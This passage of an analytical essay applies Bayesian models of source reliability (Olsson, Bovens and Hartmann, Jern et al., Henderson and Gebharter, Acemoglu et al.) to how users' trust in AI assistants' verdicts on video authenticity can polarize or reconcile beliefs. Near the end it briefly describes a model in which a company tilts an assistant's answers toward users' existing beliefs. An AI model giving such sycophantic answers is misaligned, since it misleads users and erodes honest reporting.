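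How much an assistant's report should change a person's credence also depends on what the report is about. In Bovens and Hartmann's full model, the instrument reports on a consequence of the hypothesis, which is more probable if the hypothesis is true. In their numerical example, h, r and a are all 0.5, and the consequence has a probability of 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false. A positive report then raises the credence in the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.625. By our calculation, a report on the hypothesis itself would have raised it to 0.75. Similarly, a verdict that a photograph is unaltered is weaker evidence that the event in the caption happened than that the photograph is unaltered.

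### Trust as a range of possibilities

The philosopher Erik Olsson published a model in 2011 that drops the all-or-nothing assumption. Olsson (2015), in *Answers to 5 Questions in Social Epistemology*, credits his colleague Staffan Angere with the underlying mathematics. In the model, a source's reliability is a number x, the probability that it gives the right answer. x is 0 for a source that is always wrong, 0.5 for one that guesses, and 1 for one that is always right. The user does not know x, so the model represents trust as a probability distribution τ(x) over its possible values. The average of this distribution, t, is the accuracy the user expects.

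If the clip is real, the user expects the answer "real" with probability t, and if it is fake, with probability 1−t. The likelihood ratio is therefore t/(1−t), and the credence after "real" becomes

$$h_{\text{new}} = \frac{t\,h}{t\,h + (1-t)(1-h)}$$

For trust, the user takes each possible accuracy x and multiplies its probability by the chance that a source of that accuracy would have said "real", relative to the average chance:

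$$\tau_{\text{new}}(x) = \tau(x) \times \frac{x\,h + (1-x)(1-h)}{t\,h + (1-t)(1-h)}$$

Both rules assume that a source is equally good at recognising true and false claims. Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, describe this as a simplification. The assumption poorly fits assistants that miss most fakes. The older model, with a high value of a, describes them better in this respect.

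The second rule makes expected accuracy rise when h is above 0.5 and fall when it is below. From it we can also work out the size of the change:

$$t_{\text{new}} - t = \frac{\text{variance of } \tau \times (2h-1)}{t\,h + (1-t)(1-h)}$$

The variance measures how unsure the user is about the source. One verdict should barely change a firm view of an assistant, but it should change a vague one more.

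In Olsson's model, suppose both users in the central example expect an accuracy of 0.80, with a trust distribution of 4x³, which gives more weight to high values but doesn't rule out low ones. Their beliefs again go to 0.94 and 0.50. The believer's expected accuracy rises to 0.82 and the sceptic's falls to 0.75. In the Bovens and Hartmann version, these figures are 0.85 and 0.69. The split is wider there because that model allows only two kinds of source, perfect and random, which leaves the user more uncertain. Trust also falls less in Olsson's model when the user is certain that the source has made an error. One such error lowers expected accuracy from 0.80 to 0.67.

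A source with an accuracy below 0.5 is anti-reliable, meaning it is wrong more often than right. If a user's expected accuracy for the assistant is below 0.5, a verdict of "real" lowers their credence that the clip is real. In Olsson's model, then, one verdict can push two people's beliefs in opposite directions, provided that one of them trusts the assistant and the other actively distrusts it rather than merely thinking it useless. Experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins et al., 2018) suggest that people do sometimes revise their beliefs downwards in this way.

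### Trust cannot start from nothing

In Olsson's model, a user with no opinion about either the clip or the assistant has a credence of h = 0.5 that the clip is real and a trust of t = 0.5 in the assistant. If the assistant says "real", the credence stays at 0.5 because the assistant is as likely to be wrong as right. Trust also stays at 0.5 because the verdict was neither expected nor surprising. Since neither value changes, further verdicts have no effect either, however many the assistant gives.

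In the Bovens and Hartmann model, the same user does learn something about the clip, however small r is, because the model rules out anti-reliable sources from the start. If the worst an assistant can do is answer at random, its verdict can only help. The user has assumed that much trust in the assistant without evidence. Christoph Merdes, Momme von Sydow and Ulrike Hahn examined models of this kind in *Formal models of source reliability* (2020) and concluded that they differ in subtle ways and arguably leave important normative concerns unresolved.

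One way to begin trusting sources is to presume that they are somewhat reliable. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, justify this presumption for human testimony by arguing that people would not bother to communicate unless others were right more often than wrong. They set the presumed reliability at 0.66. The argument applies less obviously to an assistant's verdicts on videos, because people have many reasons to keep using an assistant that have nothing to do with its ability to spot fakes. Its popularity is therefore little evidence of that ability.

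It is better to judge the source by its track record. Hahn and colleagues call this an outcome-based strategy, and their example is a pregnancy test, whose makers can compare its results with what happened later. NewsGuard and Maldita.es tested assistants in the same way. But a user often never learns whether a clip was real, and a new clip may be unlike any that testers have tried. The user then has to judge the source by how plausible its verdict seems.

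### Is it wrong to trust a source more because it agrees with you?

Vallinder and Olsson argue that trusting an assistant more because it confirmed what one already thought is not confirmation bias, or at least not an objectionable kind. In their view, a biased person gives supporting evidence too much weight compared with opposing evidence, whereas Olsson's rules treat the two symmetrically, raising trust after an expected message and lowering it after an unexpected one.

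In the central example, before asking, the sceptic expects "real" with probability 0.32, which would lower trust to 0.375, and "not real" with probability 0.68, which would raise it to 0.706. The probability-weighted average of these two trust levels is 0.60, the sceptic's starting trust. A person who counted agreement in full and dismissed disagreement could predict, before reading any verdict, that their trust would go up, which correct updating never allows.

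For a single verdict, then, Bayes' rule requires a user to judge the source by its answer, and refusing to do so would mean ignoring evidence. The results are less reassuring when people apply Olsson's rules repeatedly. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compared simulated people who revised their trust in this way with others who kept it fixed at 0.66. Each received ten reports on one claim. The two groups were about equally accurate, though the revisers did slightly worse when the source was well above chance. Neither group coped with an anti-reliable source, although Olsson's model explicitly allows for one. Revising trust did help somewhat when people began with accurate background knowledge.

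von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, then followed groups of 50 over time, with a claim that was always true. When reports from the world were right 66% of the time and members also talked to each other, those who revised their trust approached the truth faster at first. Later the fixed-trust groups overtook them, because some of the revising groups had split into lasting opposed camps. In the 2024 simulations by Hahn and colleagues, people who kept their trust fixed and did not communicate never split into extreme camps. Revising trust produced some splits, communication produced some, and the combination could produce more than the two separate effects added together.

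Vallinder and Olsson describe a "spiral of distrust" that can affect a single person. A decent source makes a few errors in a row, and the person comes to believe the false answer. When the source is right again, its reports look like mistakes, so trust keeps falling. Once trust is below 0.5, every correct report strengthens the false belief. In their simulations, initially trusting a source more than its accuracy warranted gave some protection. For a source that was right 60% of the time, raising initial trust from 0.6 to 0.7 improved the average gain in credence in the truth by 70%, while the equivalent increase for a source that was right 80% of the time improved it by only 9%.

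In *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel found polarization under a broad range of conditions in simulations with Olsson's model. They argue that either this polarization is rational, because Bayesian updating is the mark of rationality, or it is irrational and the model is missing something. They favour the second answer and suggest that the simulated agents lack the ability to respond to higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one's own reasoning is working.

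A simpler reason for caution is that the simulated people are not fully Bayesian. Von Sydow and colleagues call them "naive", partly because they apply the model to one report at a time. After the first verdict, belief in the claim and trust in the source are no longer independent. In the central example, the sceptic now knows that if the assistant is reliable, the clip must be real. But the simulated people keep only one figure for the claim and one distribution for the source, and treat them as independent again when the next report arrives. Their first opinion about the claim therefore counts repeatedly, first as a prior and then through the trust it has raised or lowered.

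The error can be large. We considered a user with a credence of 0.50 and the starting trust from these simulations (0.67 on average) who hears seven reports in a row from one source, all in favour of the claim. Applying Olsson's rules one report at a time raises the credence above 0.999. Tracking the link between belief and trust raises it only to 0.89, because the user still allows that the source may be consistently wrong. Much of the extreme confidence in the simulations may therefore come from ignoring this link rather than from Bayesian reasoning itself.

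The same correction applies to the believer and the sceptic. If they ask the assistant about the first clip again, and assuming a randomizer would draw a fresh answer, a second "real" should have a likelihood ratio of 1.75 for both of them. If they used only their new trust figures, the believer would give it a ratio of 5.8 and the sceptic 2.2. Their difference in trust justifies weighing verdicts differently on other clips, but not on the clip that caused the difference.

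A good track record would shrink the gap between the two users' trust in the assistant. If both had based that trust on about 100 checked answers, 80 of them right, the sceptic's expected accuracy for the assistant would fall from 0.80 only to about 0.797 after the surprising verdict of "real", compared with 0.75 in the earlier version. Their beliefs about the clip would still move to 0.94 and 0.50.

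## When does different trust in AI drive rational people apart?

In the Bovens and Hartmann model, two people who read the same verdict always shift their beliefs in the same direction, even if one trusts the assistant far more than the other does. Different trust can still drive them apart if two assistants disagree, or if one person thinks the assistant is wrong more often than right. Both cases follow from a more general result about background beliefs.

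### Agreeing on the evidence but not on what it points to

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) illustrates the result with a chess game. Two spectators, Alice and Bob, glance at an unfinished game between Smith and Jones and agree that white has the stronger position. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is. They agree about the board and about what good chess looks like, but disagree about who is playing which colour.

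Jern and colleagues consider people who agree on which factors influence the evidence and on how probable the evidence is under each combination of factors, and who can differ only in their starting credences. Such people can polarize only if some factor affects the evidence by a path that does not run through the claim itself. If a test result depends only on whether the patient has the disease, two doctors must give it the same likelihood ratio, so their credences move in the same direction. If the patient's blood sugar also affects the result, the doctors may give it different ratios.

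Henderson and Gebharter give numbers for a version of this medical example. Both doctors accept that a patient with the disease tests positive 90% of the time if their blood sugar is high and 10% if it is low. For a patient without the disease, the figures are 30% and 80%. One doctor has a credence of 0.8 that the patient has the disease and 0.8 that their blood sugar is high. For this doctor, a positive result has a probability of 0.74 with the disease and 0.40 without it, so the doctor's credence in the disease rises to 0.88. The other doctor starts with a credence of 0.2 in each. For this doctor, a positive result has a probability of 0.26 with the disease and 0.70 without it, so the credence in the disease falls to 0.08.

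Polarization can arise without carefully chosen probabilities. When Jern and colleagues drew the probabilities at random, 20,000 times per simulation, it occurred in 4.8% to 11.7% of trials, depending on how the variables were connected.

Jern and colleagues also reinterpret a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Each side came away more convinced of its own view. Suppose that participants thought most experts disagreed with them, and that research becomes unreliable when the expert consensus is wrong. Conflicting studies would then be a sign that the consensus is wrong, and each side would correctly count them in its own favour. Using the probabilities in Jern and colleagues' paper, we calculate that a supporter's belief that the death penalty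 deters crime would rise from 0.80 to 0.88, and an opponent's would fall from 0.20 to 0.12. Jern and colleagues do not claim that the participants reasoned like this, only that the data cannot rule it out.

The researchers ran their own experiment with 417 participants to control what people assumed. Each participant saw a chart of how common four fictional diseases were, two in each of two classes, and judged which class a patient's disease belonged to. They then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, one test pointed to a common disease in the likelier class and the other to a rare disease in the other class. A Bayesian would dismiss the second result as a probable error and become more certain of the likelier class. Among participants who also had to say which test was more likely to be right, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group. Among those who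 weren't asked, the share who became more certain was also higher than in the control group, but the most common response, at 40%, was to become less certain. Participants' background beliefs influenced them in the predicted direction, but many did not respond as they should under the model.

An assistant's reliability affects its verdict on a clip but not whether the clip is real. Rational people who differ in how much they trust the assistant can therefore polarize, but the case of a single assistant shows that they don't necessarily do so.

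### Two assistants that disagree

Assistants sometimes contradict each other, as Grok and ChatGPT did over the altered picture of Elon Musk and Grok and Perplexity do over some posts on X. Suppose assistant A says a clip is real and assistant B says it is fake. Henderson and Gebharter analyse this case for independent sources, where the reliability of one has no bearing on the reliability of the other. Here r_A and r_B are a user's trust in the two assistants, and *a* is again the probability that a randomizer says "real".

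We already have the likelihood ratio for A's "real". If the clip is real, B says "fake" only if it is a randomizer, which has a probability of (1−r_B)(1−a). If the clip is fake, B says so either because it is reliable or by chance, with a total probability of r_B + (1−r_B)(1−a). Multiplying the ratios for the two verdicts gives

$$\frac{P(\text{both verdicts} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{both verdicts} \mid \text{fake})} = \frac{1 + \dfrac{r_A}{a(1-r_A)}}{1 + \dfrac{r_B}{(1-a)(1-r_B)}}$$

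This is above 1, and the credence that the clip is real rises, exactly when

$$\frac{r_A/(1-r_A)}{r_B/(1-r_B)} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The left side compares the odds that A is reliable with the odds that B is. If *a* is 0.5, the user's credence moves towards the verdict of whichever assistant they trust more. If *a* is 0.9, a randomizer would probably have said "real" too, so the odds for A must be more than nine times the odds for B for the credence to rise.

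Henderson and Gebharter's example, in which *a* is 0.4, can be recast for assistants. A believer starts with a credence of 0.75 that the clip is real, and trusts A at 0.6 and B at 0.4. A sceptic starts at 0.25, and trusts A at 0.4 and B at 0.6. For the believer, the two verdicts together have a likelihood ratio of 4.75/2.11 = 2.25, and the credence rises to 0.87. For the sceptic, the ratio is 2.67/3.5 = 0.76, and the credence falls to 0.20. Both have updated correctly on the same two verdicts, and the gap between their credences has grown from 0.50 to 0.67.

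The starting credence *h* does not appear in the condition, so different priors about the clip cannot by themselves polarize two people who have the same trust in both assistants. Different trust can polarize people even if they start with the same credence. If the believer and the sceptic had both started at 0.50, the same verdicts would have moved them to 0.69 and 0.43.

The table compares four cases. In all of them, *a* is 0.4, A's verdict is "real" and B's is "fake". We calculated the figures from the formula.

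| Trust in A and B | Believer, from 0.75 | Sceptic, from 0.25 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both users: 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.43 | Both credences rise |
| Believer: 0.9 and 0.9; sceptic: 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.26 | Both credences rise |
| Believer: 0.6 and 0.4; sceptic: 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.20 | They polarize |
| Believer: 0.4 and 0.6; sceptic: 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.43 | They converge |

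In the second row, one user trusts assistants in general and the other hardly trusts them at all, but each trusts A and B equally. Their credences cannot move in opposite directions, because this equal trust cancels out of the condition and leaves only *a*. A society divided between AI enthusiasts and sceptics is therefore less at risk of this kind of polarization than one where everyone trusts AI moderately but people favour different assistants.

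Henderson and Gebharter also ask what share of possible combinations of trust levels leads to polarization. A user's trust in A and B is a point in a square whose sides run from 0 to 1. The condition divides the square into a region where the conflicting verdicts raise the user's credence and a region where they lower it. When *a* is 0.5, the boundary is the diagonal and each region is half the square. Polarization requires the believer to be in the first region and the sceptic in the second, which happens in a half times a half, or one quarter, of all combinations. For any other value of *a*, the regions are unequal and the product is smaller. When *a* is 0.9, we calculate that it is about 15%. An equal share of combinations moves the believer down and the sceptic up.

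At most a quarter of the combinations of trust levels lead to polarization, but this limit would apply to people only if every combination were equally common. If people who believe a certain kind of clip also tend to favour the assistant that judges it authentic, polarization could be much more frequent.

The analysis also assumes that the users agree on *a*, the probability that an unreliable assistant says "real". Suppose instead that two users both have a trust of 0.5 in each assistant, but one puts *a* at 80% and the other at 20%. Perhaps the first has read about missed fakes, and the second about genuine footage that an assistant dismissed. By our calculation, the same pair of verdicts would move the first user's credence from 0.50 to 0.27 and the second's from 0.50 to 0.73.

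### How the difference in trust can arise by itself

In Henderson and Gebharter's example, the users already trust different assistants when the clip appears. But people who start with identical trust can end up favouring different assistants just because they disagreed about an earlier clip.

In our own example, *a* is 0.5 and two users have a trust of 0.5 in both assistants. The believer has a credence of 0.8 that a first clip is real, and the sceptic has 0.2. A says "real" and B says "fake". The assistants cannot both be reliable, since one of them must be wrong, which leaves four possible situations:

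| Situation | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Real clip, A reliable, B a randomizer | 0.1000 | 0.0250 |
| Real clip, both randomizers | 0.0500 | 0.0125 |
| Fake clip, A a randomizer, B reliable | 0.0250 | 0.1000 |
| Fake clip, both randomizers | 0.0125 | 0.0500 |
| Total probability of these verdicts | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| New credence that the clip is real | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| New trust in A | 0.53 | 0.13 |
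| New trust in B | 0.13 | 0.53 |

Neither user changes their mind about the clip, because the two verdicts cancel out. But the believer now trusts A much more than B, and the sceptic trusts B much more than A.

Then a second clip appears, on an unrelated subject. Both users start with a credence of 0.50 that it is real, and again A says "real" and B says "fake". Both users now know that at most one of the assistants is reliable, so the formula for independent sources doesn't apply and we have to work from the table. The believer gives these verdicts a probability of 0.533 × 0.5 + 0.333 × 0.25 = 0.35 if the clip is real, and 0.133 × 0.5 + 0.333 × 0.25 = 0.15 if it is fake. The likelihood ratio is 0.35/0.15 = 2.33, which raises the believer's credence to 0.70. For the sceptic the two probabilities are swapped, so the sceptic's credence falls to 0.30.

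The two users agreed about the second clip and once trusted both assistants equally, but they have now polarized on that clip. In the corresponding example with a single assistant in the previous section, the users ended at 0.85 and 0.69, so both moved in the same direction. The polarization here is consistent with Henderson and Gebharter's result that different priors about a claim cannot polarize belief in that same claim, because these users had different priors about the first clip and polarized on the second.

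The example assumes that an assistant reliable on the first clip is also reliable on the second, which is doubtful if one is a written quotation and the other a video. It also assumes that nobody settles the first dispute. If a fact-checker proved the first clip fake, both users would conclude that A was not reliable, and their trust in B would be 0.67. The verdicts on the second clip would then lower both users' estimates from 0.50 to 0.17.

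Disagreements become linked in a similar way in a toy model by Weatherall and O'Connor. According to *Comment on “Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization”*, which reproduces the model in code, agents disbelieve evidence from others whose beliefs differ enough from their own. The agents form factions that disagree on several unrelated topics, even though everyone reports their observations honestly. Weatherall and O'Connor assume that agents distrust people with different beliefs, whereas in our example this distrust follows from Bayes' rule.

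### When one user expects the assistant to be wrong

In the model from *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (Olsson 2013), a source can be anti-reliable, meaning wrong more often than right, so a single verdict can polarize belief. Suppose two users start with a credence of 0.50 that an item is real, and one expects the AI assistant to have an accuracy of 0.8 and the other 0.3. The likelihood ratios for a verdict of "real" are 0.8/0.2 = 4 and 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, so the verdict raises the first user's credence to 0.80 and lowers the second's to 0.30. More generally, when a distrusted source reports something surprising, the person becomes more confident in what they already believed and trusts the source even less.

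Even slight distrust of a source can drive rational people apart. In an example from Olsson (2020), *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, Mary has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and expects its source to be right 54% of the time. John has a credence of 0.25 and expects the source to be right 46% of the time. One report in favour of the claim polarizes them, although by our calculation their credences move only to about 0.78 and 0.22.

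Olsson also describes a version in which John and Mary both expect the source's accuracy to be 0.5 but think it could be higher or lower. The first report changes only their trust, and the second polarizes their beliefs. This result depends on the shortcut discussed in the previous section, which treats belief and trust as independent again after each report. By our calculation, without the shortcut, neither person should change their mind after two identical reports. They think the source is as likely to be anti-reliable as to be reliable to the same degree, so the two reports are equally probable whether the claim is true or false. The case with 54% and 46% does not rely on the shortcut, because it needs only one report.

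Olsson wrote the 2020 paper in reply to Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018), who had run their own simulations with his model and blamed the resulting polarization on the agents' failure to respond to higher-order evidence. Olsson reports that they had ruled out several other causes. Groups still polarized when the researchers switched off trust updating or stopped agents from repeating a message without new information. They proposed, as a remedy, that an agent who disagrees with a peer should also lose trust in their own inquiries. Olsson points out that groups polarize even when nobody makes any inquiries, so the remedy would have no effect in those cases. His reply counts against that remedy but leaves open whether some other response to disagreement would prevent polarization. John and Mary might reconsider if they compared notes and found that their views of the source rested on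 little more than a hunch.

He also defends polarization by arguing that it can bring a group closer to the truth on average. If John starts with a credence of 0.10 in a true claim and Mary starts with 0.75, repeated reports drive them to opposite extremes, and their average credence rises from 0.425 to 0.5. But this gain depends entirely on their starting credences. If John starts at 0.25 and Mary at 0.90, the average falls from 0.575 to 0.5.

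### When is that much distrust reasonable?

Olsson anticipates the objection that John and Mary can't both be right about the source, and that being wrong about it may be a sign of irrationality. He answers that in the Bayesian tradition, rationality requires coherence but doesn't dictate anyone's starting beliefs. This answer is enough for rational polarization as we have defined it, but it gives nobody a reason to think an assistant is worse than a coin toss.

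Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, are uneasy about letting a person's priors decide whether a report counts for or against a claim, though they accept that this breaks no Bayesian rule. They add that if systematic liars are rare, people may form more accurate beliefs by ignoring the possibility that a source is one, since they will then never mistake an honest source for a liar. In their simulations, people who began with mild trust in an anti-reliable source could learn that it was anti-reliable only if they already knew how often claims of that kind were true, and even then not always. A user would therefore need outside evidence, such as test results, to justify treating an assistant's verdict as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

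A user who suspects that an assistant's owner slants its answers might seem to have such evidence. Suppose the user thinks that the assistant calls every clip that flatters the owner's party "real" and every clip that embarrasses the party "fake". The user also thinks that 80% of the flattering clips are fake and 80% of the embarrassing ones are real. By the user's own estimate, the assistant is right about only 20% of these clips.

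This still doesn't mean the user should reverse the assistant's verdicts. As the previous section explained, a fully biased source is a randomizer on any single claim. When it calls a flattering clip real, the likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the user's credence that the clip is real should stay at 0.20. Applying Olsson's rule with an expected accuracy of 0.20 would wrongly lower that credence to 0.06. A user who believes the assistant is slanted and can see which party a clip favours should ignore the verdict. In this example, polarization through anti-reliability would come from misapplying the model.

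Believing the opposite of an assistant's verdict makes sense only if the assistant is more likely to give that verdict when it is false than when it is true. This could happen with a slanted assistant if its owner made it call clips fake only when they were both embarrassing and genuine, and it otherwise said that it could not tell. A verdict of "fake" would then suggest that the clip was real.

Incompetence could have the same effect. In NewsGuard's test, Grok flagged only 5% of the AI-made videos without a logo. If it also flagged 10% of genuine clips (our invented figure, since NewsGuard tested none), it would flag genuine clips twice as often as fakes, so a verdict of "AI-made" would double the odds that a clip was genuine. An assistant could behave like this if it mistook the poor lighting and compression of hurried phone footage for signs of AI. The opposite verdict would barely change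 the odds, multiplying them by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95.

### Polarization that people can see coming

In all of these models, a rational person cannot predict which way their own credence will move. The previous section showed this for trust, and it also holds for belief, by the martingale property of Bayesian updating. Before reading any verdicts, the believer in our carry-over example should expect to end up, on average, at 0.50 on the second clip, because the assistants might have given different answers.

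The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks that real polarization often violates this property. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, he argues that people sort themselves into ideological groups and that their beliefs therefore often change in predictable ways. If so, differences in background beliefs or in trust cannot make such changes rational, as Dorst (2023) says explicitly in *Rational Polarization* about the accounts by Jern and colleagues and by Henderson and Gebharter. For example, a user who knows in advance that a favourite assistant will say "real" learns nothing when it does. The two accounts still show that rational people can polarize, but they cannot explain polarization that those people could foresee.

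Dorst's own explanation is ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence to which the rational response is not obvious. Dorst proves that ambiguity is necessary and sufficient for predictable polarization to be rational, assuming that rational updates respect the value of evidence. That assumption means, roughly, that people should expect to do at least as well by using their evidence as by ignoring it.

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a critical post, quotes one of his examples. A coin toss decides whether Haley sees a string of letters that can be completed to form a word (heads) or one that can't (tails), and she has seven seconds to look at it. If a completion exists, she may spot it and become much more confident of heads. If none exists, she can't be sure she hasn't missed one, so her confidence should fall only a little. Dorst concludes that it is rational for her confidence in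 heads to rise on average, and that she can know this beforehand.

The post defends the standard Bayesian reply, which is that Haley should update on the answer to the most detailed question she can always answer. Suppose that question is whether a word has come to mind, and that she finds a word in half of the strings that have one. Finding a word raises her probability that the string has one to 1, and finding none should lower it from 0.50 to 0.33. She finds a word a quarter of the time and finds none three quarters of the time, so by our calculation her average probability is still 0.50.

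People who inspect clips for signs of AI are in a similar position to Haley. A sixth finger is strong evidence of AI, but it is hard to know how much finding nothing wrong should reassure them. If Dorst is right, someone who examines only the clips they dislike could rationally expect to grow more suspicious of them. On the standard view they could not, because finding nothing should lower their suspicion enough to offset, on average, the increase from finding a flaw.

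## Does asking more often, or asking more assistants, bring people back together?

The examples so far ended after one or two verdicts, but people ask about many clips, and some ask several assistants about the same clip. Statisticians have long argued that enough shared evidence makes people's starting points irrelevant. If so, the disagreements in the last section would be temporary.

### Why shared evidence should produce agreement

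In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage argued that a Bayesian who gives the truth any probability above zero will eventually learn it, as long as the evidence bears on it. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) point out in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that two such people who see the same evidence should therefore end up agreeing, however far apart they began.

They agree because likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose, in our own example, that ten assistants judge one clip, that each is right 80% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. Eight answer "real" and two "not real". Each "real" multiplies the odds that the clip is real by 4, and each "not real" divides them by 4, so the ten verdicts multiply the odds by 4⁶, or 4,096. A sceptic who started with a probability of 0.20 moves to 0.999, and a believer who started at 0.80 moves to 0.9999. The believer's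 odds are still 16 times the sceptic's, but both are now practically certain that the clip is real.

The argument requires that neither person start at exactly 0 or 1, because no evidence can move those credences. Both must also see the same verdicts, the errors must be independent, and both people must know how the verdicts relate to the truth. The last condition can be relaxed somewhat. Hahn and colleagues note that people who misjudge the quality of independent evidence still converge on the truth if they are right about which way it points. A user who thinks the ten assistants are right 60% of the time would reach the truth more slowly than one who thinks they are right 90% of the time, and a user who thinks they are usually wrong would become sure of the wrong answer.

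David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem in 1962. If two people agree on which events have zero probability, their forecasts of future signals converge as their shared record of signals grows. For example, two users who have read the same thousand verdicts from Grok should come to agree on how often its next verdicts will be "real". They can still disagree about whether the clips are real, because the theorem covers only their forecasts of the verdicts.

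### When the same record fits two explanations

Suppose an assistant calls 90% of the clips about some war real. One explanation is that it never errs and 90% of the clips are genuine. Another is that only half are genuine, and the assistant calls all of those real along with 80% of the fakes, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. A trusting user who believes the first explanation and a suspicious user who believes the second will expect the same share of "real" verdicts, so no number of verdicts can favour one explanation over the other. But when the assistant next calls a clip real, the trusting user will be certain that it is genuine, while the suspicious user will put the probability at 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

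Economists call this an identification problem, and Acemoglu and colleagues built a model of it. Two people watch the same endless series of signals, each of them *a* or *b*, about a state of the world that is either A or B. In the standard version of the model, they know how often *a* occurs in each state. In the new version they are unsure, and each has a probability density for that frequency, f_A if the state is A and f_B if it is B. Eventually both know ρ, the actual share of *a* signals, and each person's odds settle at

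$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{all signals})}{P(B \mid \text{all signals})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{f_A(\rho)}{f_B(\rho)}$$

In the standard version, the likelihood ratio keeps moving towards infinity or zero and overwhelms any prior. Here it approaches a finite number above zero, as long as neither person has ruled out any frequency in advance. People who interpret the signals the same way but have different priors will therefore never fully agree, and people with different densities can end up on opposite sides.

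In the war example, let A be "90% of the clips are genuine" and B "half of them are", and let *a* be the verdict "real". The trusting user might find a 90% share of "real" verdicts four times as plausible under A as under B. The suspicious user might find it four times as plausible under B, because they think the assistant is so biased towards "real" that it would have given that verdict even more often if A were true. If both start by giving A a probability of 0.50, the trusting user ends at 0.80 and the suspicious user at 0.20, and more verdicts will not change that.

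Acemoglu and colleagues prove that substantial disagreement can remain even when people are only slightly unsure about the signals. However the standard model is set up, there is a way of adding a vanishingly small amount of uncertainty that has this effect.

We can put numbers into their illustration. Of a very long series of independent verdicts on one claim, 80% support it. A sceptic starts with a credence of 1/3 and is 99% sure that between 79% and 81% of the verdicts will be right. A believer starts at 2/3 and is 99% sure that between 74% and 76% will be right. Both give the remaining 1% to the possibility that the verdicts are uninformative, in which case any share could occur. The sceptic sees the share they expected and moves to 0.9996. The believer sees a share they thought almost impossible, concludes that the verdicts are uninformative, and stays at 0.67. Before seeing the verdicts,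 each was about 99% sure that they would learn the truth and that the other would not.

Acemoglu and colleagues give an example in which most people would react much as the believer does, though the reaction may look unreasonable. A university president hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there would be a strong case for promoting a candidate, but two thousand would make the president doubt what she had heard about the journal.

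How much disagreement remains depends on the form of the uncertainty. In one family of cases that Acemoglu and colleagues analyse, slight uncertainty causes little lasting disagreement if the probability of unexpected frequencies falls off as quickly as in a normal distribution. If it falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, an unexpected frequency never becomes overwhelming evidence for either state, and the disagreement lasts. They also show that when the uncertainty is small enough, people's beliefs stay close together for a long time before they separate. People read only a limited number of verdicts, so that long period of agreement may be all that matters in practice.

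For AI assistants, however, the uncertainty is not small. NewsGuard's test, for instance, did not measure how often assistants call genuine videos fake. The identification problem in the war example is therefore a bigger obstacle to agreement than the fragility result.

### What checked verdicts can do

Savage's argument is about evidence that accumulates on a single question. But nearly every clip raises a new question about authenticity, and a verdict on one clip is no evidence about the next. Only the assistant's reliability carries over from one clip to the next, so long experience can bring users closer to agreement only by bringing their levels of trust in the assistant closer. For that, they need to find out which verdicts were right.

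We can represent a user's trust in the assistant with a Beta distribution, which works like a tally of right and wrong answers. A user with a Beta(8, 2) distribution trusts the assistant as if they had seen it get eight answers right and two wrong, so they expect an accuracy of 0.80. A user with Beta(2, 8) expects 0.20. Each verdict they can check adds one to the right or wrong count. In our example, both users see the same checks, and 70% of the verdicts are right.

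| Checked verdicts | Trusting user expects | Distrustful user expects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

After *n* checks, the gap is 6/(10 + *n*), regardless of how many verdicts were right. The distrustful user's expectation passes 0.50 after about 15 checks, and from then on both users take a verdict of "real" as evidence that a clip is real. If both rate a new clip at 0.50, that verdict moves them to 0.71 and 0.65 after 100 checks, compared with 0.80 and 0.20 at the start.

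Now suppose they read the same 100 verdicts but never learn which were right. If they initially give every clip a 0.50 chance of being real, and the assistant is equally accurate on real and fake clips, their trust in it stays at exactly 0.80 and 0.20. They expect half the verdicts to be "real" however accurate the assistant is, so they learn nothing about its accuracy from the verdicts.

Checks have this effect only if both users accept them. Von Sydow and colleagues point out that learning from outcomes treats the outcomes as completely reliable, which raises the question of how anyone can justify trusting them. Two users who believe different fact-checkers could reach different counts of how many of the assistant's verdicts were right. The assistant's accuracy must also stay stable, but a company can replace the underlying model at any time.

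Which answers people check also matters. People who check only the surprising ones get a skewed sample, and the company behind the assistant may respond to that habit. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its assistant to look as reliable on every topic as it is on the advertised ones. In their model, if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by shifting some answers towards what the user already believes.

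### Using one's own judgment as the yardstick

Users who never learn the truth can still compare an assistant's verdicts with their own impressions. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, show how a slight bias in those impressions can lead to a large difference in trust. In their model, a person considers a long series of issues and never learns the truth about any of them. On each issue, the person has a view based on their own reasoning or experience and reads a source's report. The person infers the source's accuracy from how closely its reports match their own views over time.

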